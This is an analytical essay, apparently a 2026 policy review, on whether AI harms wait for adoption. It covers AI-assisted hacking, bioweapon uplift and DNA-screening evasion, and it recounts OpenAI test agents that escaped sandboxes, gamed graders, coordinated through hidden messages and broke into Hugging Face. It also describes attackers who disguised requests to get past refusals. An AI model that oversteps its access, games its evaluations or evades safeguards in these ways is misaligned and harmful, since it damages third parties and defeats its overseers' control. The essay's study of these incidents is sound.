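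Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for the same outcome. It distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the wider economy, and the feedback loop can continue if only the narrow ones improve. Even that acceleration may be brief. If software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast, and other parts of the process then limit the speed of progress.

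This is a good reply to the claim that automated research would quickly transform the economy, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow progress on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Breaking into computers is also easy to check, since an attacker knows at once whether he got in. A model could therefore become exceptionally good at hacking while remaining useless for managing a factory. Designing a pathogen is different because the design has to be tested in a laboratory.

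AI companies can also overcome some external bottlenecks by spending money. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second, economic loop, in which more capable models bring in revenue or investment, and the company spends it on chips and data that make the next model more capable. Reed's argument would still apply to data that can only be gathered over time, such as the results of a long medical trial. But an AI company can pay lawyers or engineers to set problems for its models and judge the answers, without waiting for their employers to adopt AI. Limits on electricity and capital may eventually slow this loop too.

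### Evidence that would favour either side

The frontier view would have stronger support if AI systems developed largely inside a laboratory became good at the messy work of many professions with little real-world practice. A further rise in benchmark scores would be weaker evidence and would not settle the question. The frontier view would also be strengthened if progress kept accelerating at a company whose staff and computing had stopped growing, because outside inputs could no longer explain the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, but her claim is about the speed of progress, which growing inputs could still help explain.

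Narayanan and Kapoor's position would look stronger if scores on well-defined tasks kept rising while AI still failed at the longer tasks that Naam examined, or if an acceleration faded once the easy improvements had been made. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of computing, which should rise if algorithms are improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip becomes more valuable. Outsiders can observe this price, but an ordinary investment boom would also raise it.

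Companies could provide much better evidence than any of this. Cunningham and colleagues propose that they give research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they suggest asking managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help little, computing power is the bottleneck, and a large supply of AI systems doing research would help little too.

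### Harms that grow with use

Some harms rise with adoption. Companion chatbots can create dependence only in people who use them, and AI can displace only workers whose employers or customers adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their original essay substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, though most occupations had seen nothing comparable. Their guide mentions AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user appears to feed delusions. When OpenAI replaced an older model in 2025, many users protested at losing its "personality". This suggests they were attached to it, but does not show how many people were harmed.

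These harms surprised most observers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written about chatbots and mental health but had not foreseen this form of the problem. Some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not occurred when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. They also recall that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. Slow adoption gives society time to respond to a harm once people have recognised it, but it does not help them recognise it, and millions may depend on the product by the time they do.

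Whether such harms could become catastrophic depends on how a catastrophe happens. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event caused by very advanced AI, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions and economy until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

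Job losses among translators are painful, but they could not plausibly cause a collapse on their own. Losses across most occupations might, because governments would lose tax revenue just as more people needed support. Workers would also lose the power to refuse to cooperate, which could make it easier for a small group to concentrate power. The executives' forecasts don't suggest losses on this scale in the next three years. The risk from dependence on chatbots is harder to assess. If much of the population relied on two or three companies' models for advice, one faulty update could mislead many of them at once during an epidemic or a disputed election.

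Accumulative risk fits the deployment view because it grows with use and leaves many opportunities to intervene. It also makes that view less comforting, because each harm may look too small to justify a strong response, and weakened institutions would be more vulnerable to a decisive catastrophe. For example, a hospital whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI will suffer more from an attack on its computers than one that adopted AI late, even if the attacker uses the same model against both.

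## Whether attackers have to wait for adoption

A criminal attacking a hospital's computers needs a computer, an internet connection and a way past the hospital's defences. A bioterrorist also needs dangerous material, laboratory equipment and the skill to handle both. A capable AI model can therefore help a hacker with most of an attack, but it leaves a bioterrorist with much of the work still to do. Neither needs a committee's approval to buy the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor granted in 2026. But both have to learn to use it, and there is now some evidence of how long that takes.

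Narayanan and Kapoor's original 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute complained of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how hostile users employ AI. Much of the evidence since then comes from Anthropic, which investigates accounts that misuse its Claude models. Its reports cover only the misuse of Claude that it caught and chose to publish, so they are good evidence of what attackers have managed to do but not of how often they do it.

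### How quickly hackers took up AI

Anthropic and OpenAI launched their programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, in the spring of 2025. That August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that had used Claude Code. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

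In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more ambitious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and made public in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators built a program that split each attack into small tasks, each resembling routine security work, and passed these to copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

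Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. But people chose the targets, built the program and decided when to go further, so their 10% to 20% included most of the judgement. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Well-funded spies also break into foreign companies without AI, and Anthropic did not estimate how many of the 30 targets this group would have breached without Claude.

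The method spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download free programs that do much of what the Chinese group had to build for itself. Suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. At another victim, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it when they did.

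Attackers therefore went through the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, from capability to product to general use, on a small scale and in about a year. Criminals usually lose only time when a break-in fails, so they can skip the careful testing that a hospital needs. They also don't have to reorganize a factory to use the technology.

Even so, most hackers have not handed whole attacks over to AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software before an attack. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which is harder because the attacker has to react to what is there. These accounts also had the highest risk scores.

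The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail. Their score also measures how worrying the AI's help was, so the rise does not show that attacks succeeded more often. Their most relevant finding here is that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. If that holds more widely, limited skill no longer keeps many people from attempting attacks that once required a team.

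Hackers did all this without the best models. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were on general sale. The company found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. This counts against a simple version of the frontier view, since the harm so far has come from models some way behind the frontier. It may also mean that restrictions on the best models have worked.

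### Capabilities that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic explained that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that these abilities would soon spread to less scrupulous people. Its Project Glasswing programme gave the model to about 50 partners to let them repair important software first. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

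Anthropic's own tests suggest a sudden jump in the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that each attempt started from a crash already found, that the test left out several of Firefox's protections, and that nobody outside Anthropic had repeated it.

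The UK AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks, or "ranges". In April, the model became the first to complete the 32-step attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. By late May, the institute had found that the model could solve both of its ranges, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes. The ranges have no active defenders, so these results apply best to organisations whose networks nobody is monitoring.

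In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right about finding flaws, since Z.ai's figures put its open-weight GLM-5.3 level with the later Mythos 5 on that task. But the institute's ranges test whether a model can complete a whole attack, and Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on those tests when it appeared.

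OpenAI reached a similar point in September. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous abilities, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level, seven months after it had first treated a model as "High". Two days later it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and it planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities.

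The rating is OpenAI's judgement of what Astra could do without safeguards. It supports the frontier view insofar as OpenAI considered the model dangerous before any customer had it. But OpenAI released the model anyway, assuming it could separate the dangerous abilities from the rest by controlling access. Those controls have to withstand people determined to get around them. When Anthropic shut down one group of resellers that evaded its regional restrictions, the operator was back within days.

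### The comparison with earlier bug-finding tools

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with the free bug-finding tools that ended up helping defenders. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and record which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution tools work out which inputs would reach a particular piece of code. Defenders paid for much of the development, and Google has since added language models to its own fuzzing tools.

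The comparison with fuzzers works well for finding flaws. A company that runs a bug-finding tool on its own code can fix whatever the tool finds, and each fix permanently removes a possible attack. Glasswing also gave selected defenders a head start, with access to Mythos Preview before any similar model was on sale, whereas attackers could download fuzzers as soon as defenders could.

The comparison with fuzzers works less well for exploiting flaws than for finding them. A fuzzer reports that a program has crashed, and somebody then has to work out whether and how an attacker could use the crash. Few people can do that, which protected many systems with known flaws. Mythos Preview did it in most of its attempts on Firefox, though with several protections switched off. In another of Anthropic's tests, turning a known flaw in Linux into full control of the machine took less than a day and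 cost under $2,000.

The best evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view is that no wave of attacks has followed so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered since the programme began. Attackers were known to have exploited two of them. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has been among the programme's harshest critics. His figure is reassuring, but it covers only flaws that have become public and attacks that somebody noticed. It also leaves out attacks that use stolen passwords or fraudulent emails, which AI can make easier without any new flaw.

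### Who repairs the flaws, and how fast

Defenders gain from a bug-finding tool only if somebody repairs the bugs. Companies that own their code have done this quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic's business customers used its publicly available Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own software.

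Much of the world's software also depends on open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. These maintainers receive security reports much faster than they can deal with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of internet traffic, used to receive about nine security messages a month and now receives roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called his project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

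The figures for what they have repaired depend on what one counts:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures for reports and repairs come from a public count by Anthropic (2026). VulnCheck used a lower number for repairs, the 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, and divided it by all 37,966 possible flaws. Garrity called the resulting rate of about 0.6% a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the possible flaws, or "candidates", as everything Claude suspected before anybody had checked it. The 12% rate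 is a better measure of how well maintainers are coping, and it has doubled since May.

The repair rate is still low. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The situation is somewhat better than this, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it and many of the reports were recent. Maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder publishes the details.

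Many of the unrepaired flaws may also be unimportant. Outside security firms confirmed 91% of the 1,900 possible flaws they had reviewed by May, but Anthropic probably sent them the most promising ones. Mythos Preview rated eight flaws in one group as critical, but independent reviewers upheld that rating for only one. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. The model's owner loses very little from a false alarm, but a volunteer has to spend an evening disproving it.

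The backlog matters more to Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison than the quality of any one model. Fuzzers eventually helped defenders because people built up the staff, funding and habits needed to act on what the tools found. The same work has begun again. By Infosecurity Magazine's count, companies and foundations announced at least five large projects to help maintainers within about two months. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a federal programme meant to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs. These are the kinds of public investment that Kapoor and Narayanan call for, but they started after the capability arrived.

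### Hospitals, schools and others at the end of the line

A hospital or school usually has to wait for its supplier to repair software, and then check that the new version does not break anything else. Glasswing's partners are mostly suppliers that make these repairs. Repairing a browser protects a school that updates its browsers automatically, but it does not protect a scanner or heating system running on software nobody has updated for years.

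Large firms can pay to get fixes sooner. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a programme in which IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in common building blocks of business software. They adapted each fix to the older versions that customers were still running, which spares customers a risky upgrade. Hospitals need this kind of help, but organisations outside the programme have to wait for the public version. The two companies did not say which software was affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are waiting for a fix.

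Finding more software flaws would not help these organisations much. In a July survey of over 80 senior American security managers, 37% said their biggest obstacle to securing the software they depend on was that they detected more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend their next funds on more detection. Kapoor and Narayanan want testing for hospitals and schools, which is a start, but a school that receives a list of 50 flaws also needs somebody to fix them.

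Restrictions on dangerous models can also make defence harder. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It reportedly could not use American frontier models to defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if developers made models useless for security work, defenders would lose a powerful tool while determined attackers could train their own models.

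Anthropic tries to solve this with a verification programme that lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Such a programme can work for an organisation that enrols in advance, but it is much less useful to a school that has never heard of it and discovers an intruder in its network on a Sunday night.

In hacking, the time attackers take to adopt AI delays the harm very little. Models on general sale are good enough for theft and extortion, so capability no longer limits ordinary crime. Access still limits the use of the most dangerous abilities, though probably for months at most. The amount of damage depends mainly on defence, especially how long repairs take to reach the machines that need them. Slow institutions make this delay worse. The deployment view, carefully stated, is right about the speed of attackers, but its confidence in defenders is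 not justified for hospitals and schools until repairs happen faster than they have in 2026.

### What AI adds for a novice in the laboratory

Attackers who want to use a model to make biological weapons face more obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan list materials, specialised equipment and "tacit know-how", the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and can seldom write down. Even with a perfect explanation from a model, someone can ruin a procedure with an unsteady hand or a dirty bench. If such skill is the main obstacle, a better explanation should make little difference to a novice.

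The research organisation Active Site tested this directly in a trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks that were chosen to resemble the stages of work with viruses but involved nothing dangerous. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

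The main measure was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this measure, the models gave novices no detectable help beyond what they could find online, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed.

But so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points or raising it by six. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and even that could be due to chance. In a further analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times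 as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a small disadvantage) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

The trial is strong evidence that in mid-2025 AI could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a summer. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models have improved greatly since and nobody has published a similar trial with newer ones. The participants were also ordinary volunteers with limited time, whereas a terrorist group could choose its most able members and let them practise for years. But the volunteers had a working laboratory and legal supplies, which a terrorist group would have to obtain without attracting attention.

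### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers can no longer rely on their own tests to rule out the danger. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were clearly far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says that the evidence for its current models is uncertain and that it "cannot make that same assurance" about them. As a precaution, it released Claude Fable 5 with stronger restrictions on biological questions.

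Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published with the models in June 2026, is more specific. The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not crossed its threshold for helping people create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Both findings can be true because a model can save an experienced team a great deal of time without enabling it to do anything it couldn't have done otherwise. But the second finding is only slightly reassuring, because the result was close and the company set the threshold, ran the tests and decided the result itself.

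These findings concern people who already have a laboratory, whereas the 2025 trial concerned people who had never worked in one. AI may help people with laboratories considerably while doing little for novices. That would be the opposite of the usual worry, that AI will put biological weapons within anyone's reach. Physical obstacles would also give society the least protection against the actors AI helps most, since those actors already have a laboratory.

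### Scientists who already have the means

The most concrete evidence comes from five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. One exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Another used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete application in about an hour for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other cases concerned another virus, venoms and toxins. Several of the projects had state support.

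Safeguards on the models helped in some of these cases. Anthropic's automatic filters limited the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and the company estimates that he got little more than help with planning and data analysis. But the filters let the smallpox-related application through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also let through most of the work on toxins because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Filters that check one request at a time cannot determine whether the user wants a painkiller or a poison.

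Anthropic had even less control over who used Claude. All five users reached it from places where Anthropic does not offer it, or through accounts that hid who they were. If Claude would refuse a request, one reseller automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that developers should offer advanced biological help only to users whose identity and institution they have verified.

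Verifying customers would keep out anonymous users of a resale service, though its effectiveness depends on other developers doing the same. It would not stop a state programme that trains its own model or adapts an open-weight one. AI shortens work that such a programme could already do, so whether it goes ahead depends mainly on whether its government wants the weapon and fears the consequences of being caught.

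None of the five cases involved a terrorist group. Anthropic did find a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its purpose by spreading the work over many sessions, so it had clearly learned to use AI well. It then test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. A rocket is a very different weapon from a virus, but the case shows that an armed group can quickly adopt AI for the computer work and still get stuck on the rest.

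No terrorists appear in these reports, but this is only weak evidence that none have tried to use AI for biology. A careful group would describe its work as medical research, and one that used an open-weight model would leave no record with any developer. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a violent purpose tend to be unsophisticated, so its investigators are most likely to catch the groups with the least chance of success.

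### Screening orders for DNA

Because attackers need physical materials, governments can act where those materials are sold. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen each order for known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Kapoor and Narayanan would also track dangerous materials more closely and have trusted experts try to defeat the controls to find gaps.

Screening is far from complete. The United States adopted a framework in 2024 under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. It did not cover customers who use private money. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a stronger replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. A supplier that screens carefully bears costs that less careful competitors avoid, so voluntary screening tends to leave gaps where an attacker would look for them.

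AI can also weaken the screening itself. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that existing software often failed to recognise the DNA that codes for them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and several released improved versions, which caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. Defenders used the warning as they should, but this was a fairly easy case because a few suppliers could install the update and hospitals did not have to do anything.

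The difficulty of the physical steps is still the main obstacle to a biological attack by a novice or small terrorist group. AI has probably lowered the knowledge barrier, but the 2025 trial gives no sign that it had removed the skill barrier, and nobody knows how much better the models of late 2026 would do. Screening adds protection only where suppliers do it, and it cannot stop a laboratory that already has the material. Experienced state laboratories can already carry out the physical steps, so model capability and developers' control over who may use the models matter more there.

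The lack of AI-assisted biological attacks is unrelated to the caution that keeps hospitals from buying new software. If a future model could watch a beginner through a camera and guide their lab work, or if commercial laboratories let anonymous customers order experiments online, the physical barrier to an attack could fall while hospitals were still deciding whether to use AI.

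## Whether a misaligned system can do harm before it is released

A misaligned system could do harm before any customer buys it or learns to use it, because it may already be running inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor's response to this danger relies partly on the premise that organisations give a system power only after it has proved reliable in minor tasks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, although nobody had given them power over anything important.

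### The attack on Hugging Face

The two most detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

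To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI switched off some usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept the agent away from the internet and other agents. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with more safeguards.

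Many of the tasks were impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among these 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for others in a piece of shared software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

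The agents apparently carried out the attack to learn how ExploitGym graded its tasks. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. According to their written reasoning, they expected a grader to check how they had got the answers, and they hoped Hugging Face held clues about how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers, without the attack.

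The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They went from controlling one unit to administrator-level access to several parts of the company's infrastructure in under 13 hours. They also copied four private collections of source code. The damage was modest by comparison. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, by Hugging Face's own count, five customer datasets and one internal database were affected, and nothing harmful was passed on to users. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

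The attack ended before OpenAI noticed it. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the others, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and said an autonomous AI system had driven the attack "end to end" (quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*), but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI found out four days later. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

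The victim expelled the intruders without OpenAI's help, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in defences downstream of the model. The incident is less encouraging about developers, since OpenAI had run the agents for days without knowing that they were attacking another company.

### What the minor tasks revealed

The premise about trust concerns power that people choose to give. OpenAI had given its agents a test, and the agents found passwords and exploited flaws to gain access that OpenAI had not given them.

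The premise also implies that a bad system will reveal itself while the stakes are low. This part held up well. OpenAI's report describes more than two months of warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get around its network restrictions to finish a spreadsheet task |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent do so |
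| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared software service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face |

The spreadsheet task is a good example of a flaw that shows up in minor work. The agent needed files it could not reach, and it tried to break the restrictions instead of reporting the problem. But early warnings help only if the people who see them can recognise a pattern and have the authority to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI's own report, the leaders of its incident response did not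 know how significant the agents' messages were when they dealt with the 5 July problem.

Training creates a further difficulty for the premise, because the tasks change a system as well as test it. The system becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so thousands of minor tasks can improve its scores while making its behavior worse. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original and copied it, and the automatic scoring rewarded the copy. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model, as did attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computers.

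OpenAI has since shown that it can hold back a model it does not trust. In the autumn it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. This is better evidence for the premise than any promise, since a company gives up money and prestige when it cancels a leading model. Grok, by contrast, returned quickly after its "MechaHitler" episode. However, OpenAI acted only after months of bad publicity, and it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Holding a model back also protects only its would-be customers. It would not have helped Hugging Face, which was harmed by a model that OpenAI was never going to sell.

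### Incidents at other developers, and since

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Several other incidents make that description harder to accept.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Separately, a Claude agent tried social engineering (manipulating people instead of machines) during hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three such incidents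 at OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 on its scale for loss of control. In each, a model crossed its boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

In September, OpenAI published six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, along with a new system for disclosing them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* mentions agents that attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious programs. Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened* reports that OpenAI's models got into data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the company had notified dozens of outside organisations. On 20 September, OpenAI's most advanced model escaped from a sandbox again, and the company paused it.

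Mowshowitz also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents between them. That figure is hard to interpret because both companies run enormous numbers of agents, many of the incidents may be trivial, and outsiders don't know how many runs there were or how the companies define an incident. The Decoder's report that METR had documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies is more informative, because it means one company's carelessness with its sandbox cannot be the whole explanation.

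### Dangerous capability or bad management

People who hold the frontier view see the attack on Hugging Face as confirmation that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has it. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model. If danger rose and fell with adoption, this model should have been among the safest advanced models in the world. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, says in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that he had never seen a language model act so autonomously in a hacking operation. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

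Many security specialists see the incident as an ordinary failure of engineering and management. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said basic engineering practice "could have perfectly prevented this incident". In *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*, Paganini (2026) blames weakly isolated test systems and agents with too much access. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry about the legal effect of calling the agents "rogue". By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. If they focus on the model's behaviour, they may overlook the managers who designed the test and decided to keep running it, which would help OpenAI's defence.

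*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, uses a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called an accident "normal" if it results from small faults that combine in a complicated system whose parts depend closely on each other. He thought such accidents were bound to happen now and then, even in well-run organisations. The Hugging Face incident partly fits this description, because impossible tasks, unknown software flaws and staff who each saw only a piece of the problem all contributed. To that extent, better management would make such incidents rarer but would not end them.

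The evidence of bad management is strong. OpenAI had repeated warnings and restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had seized control of a shared service. Bad management explains how the agents got out, but not what they could do afterwards. They found flaws in commercial software that its maker did not know about, and they overcame the defences of a company that had no part in OpenAI's mistakes. A much weaker model in the same sandbox would probably have failed its task and stopped. The harm required both a capable model and a careless developer, so the incident does not fully support either side.

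Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this conclusion in their own response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They write that the AI safety community has treated the incidents as an alignment crisis, while security practitioners have treated them as negligence, and that both groups have made important points. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how these companies are run, so that control techniques already described in research papers become practical tools that staff actually use.

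OpenAI's later experiments support their preference for control. The company measured how often its models attacked surrounding computers during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that come with its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it examined. These tests are preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself, already knowing what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. As an illustration, applying it directly to the 700 attackers would have left seven, and a single agent found the first working credentials for Hugging Face.

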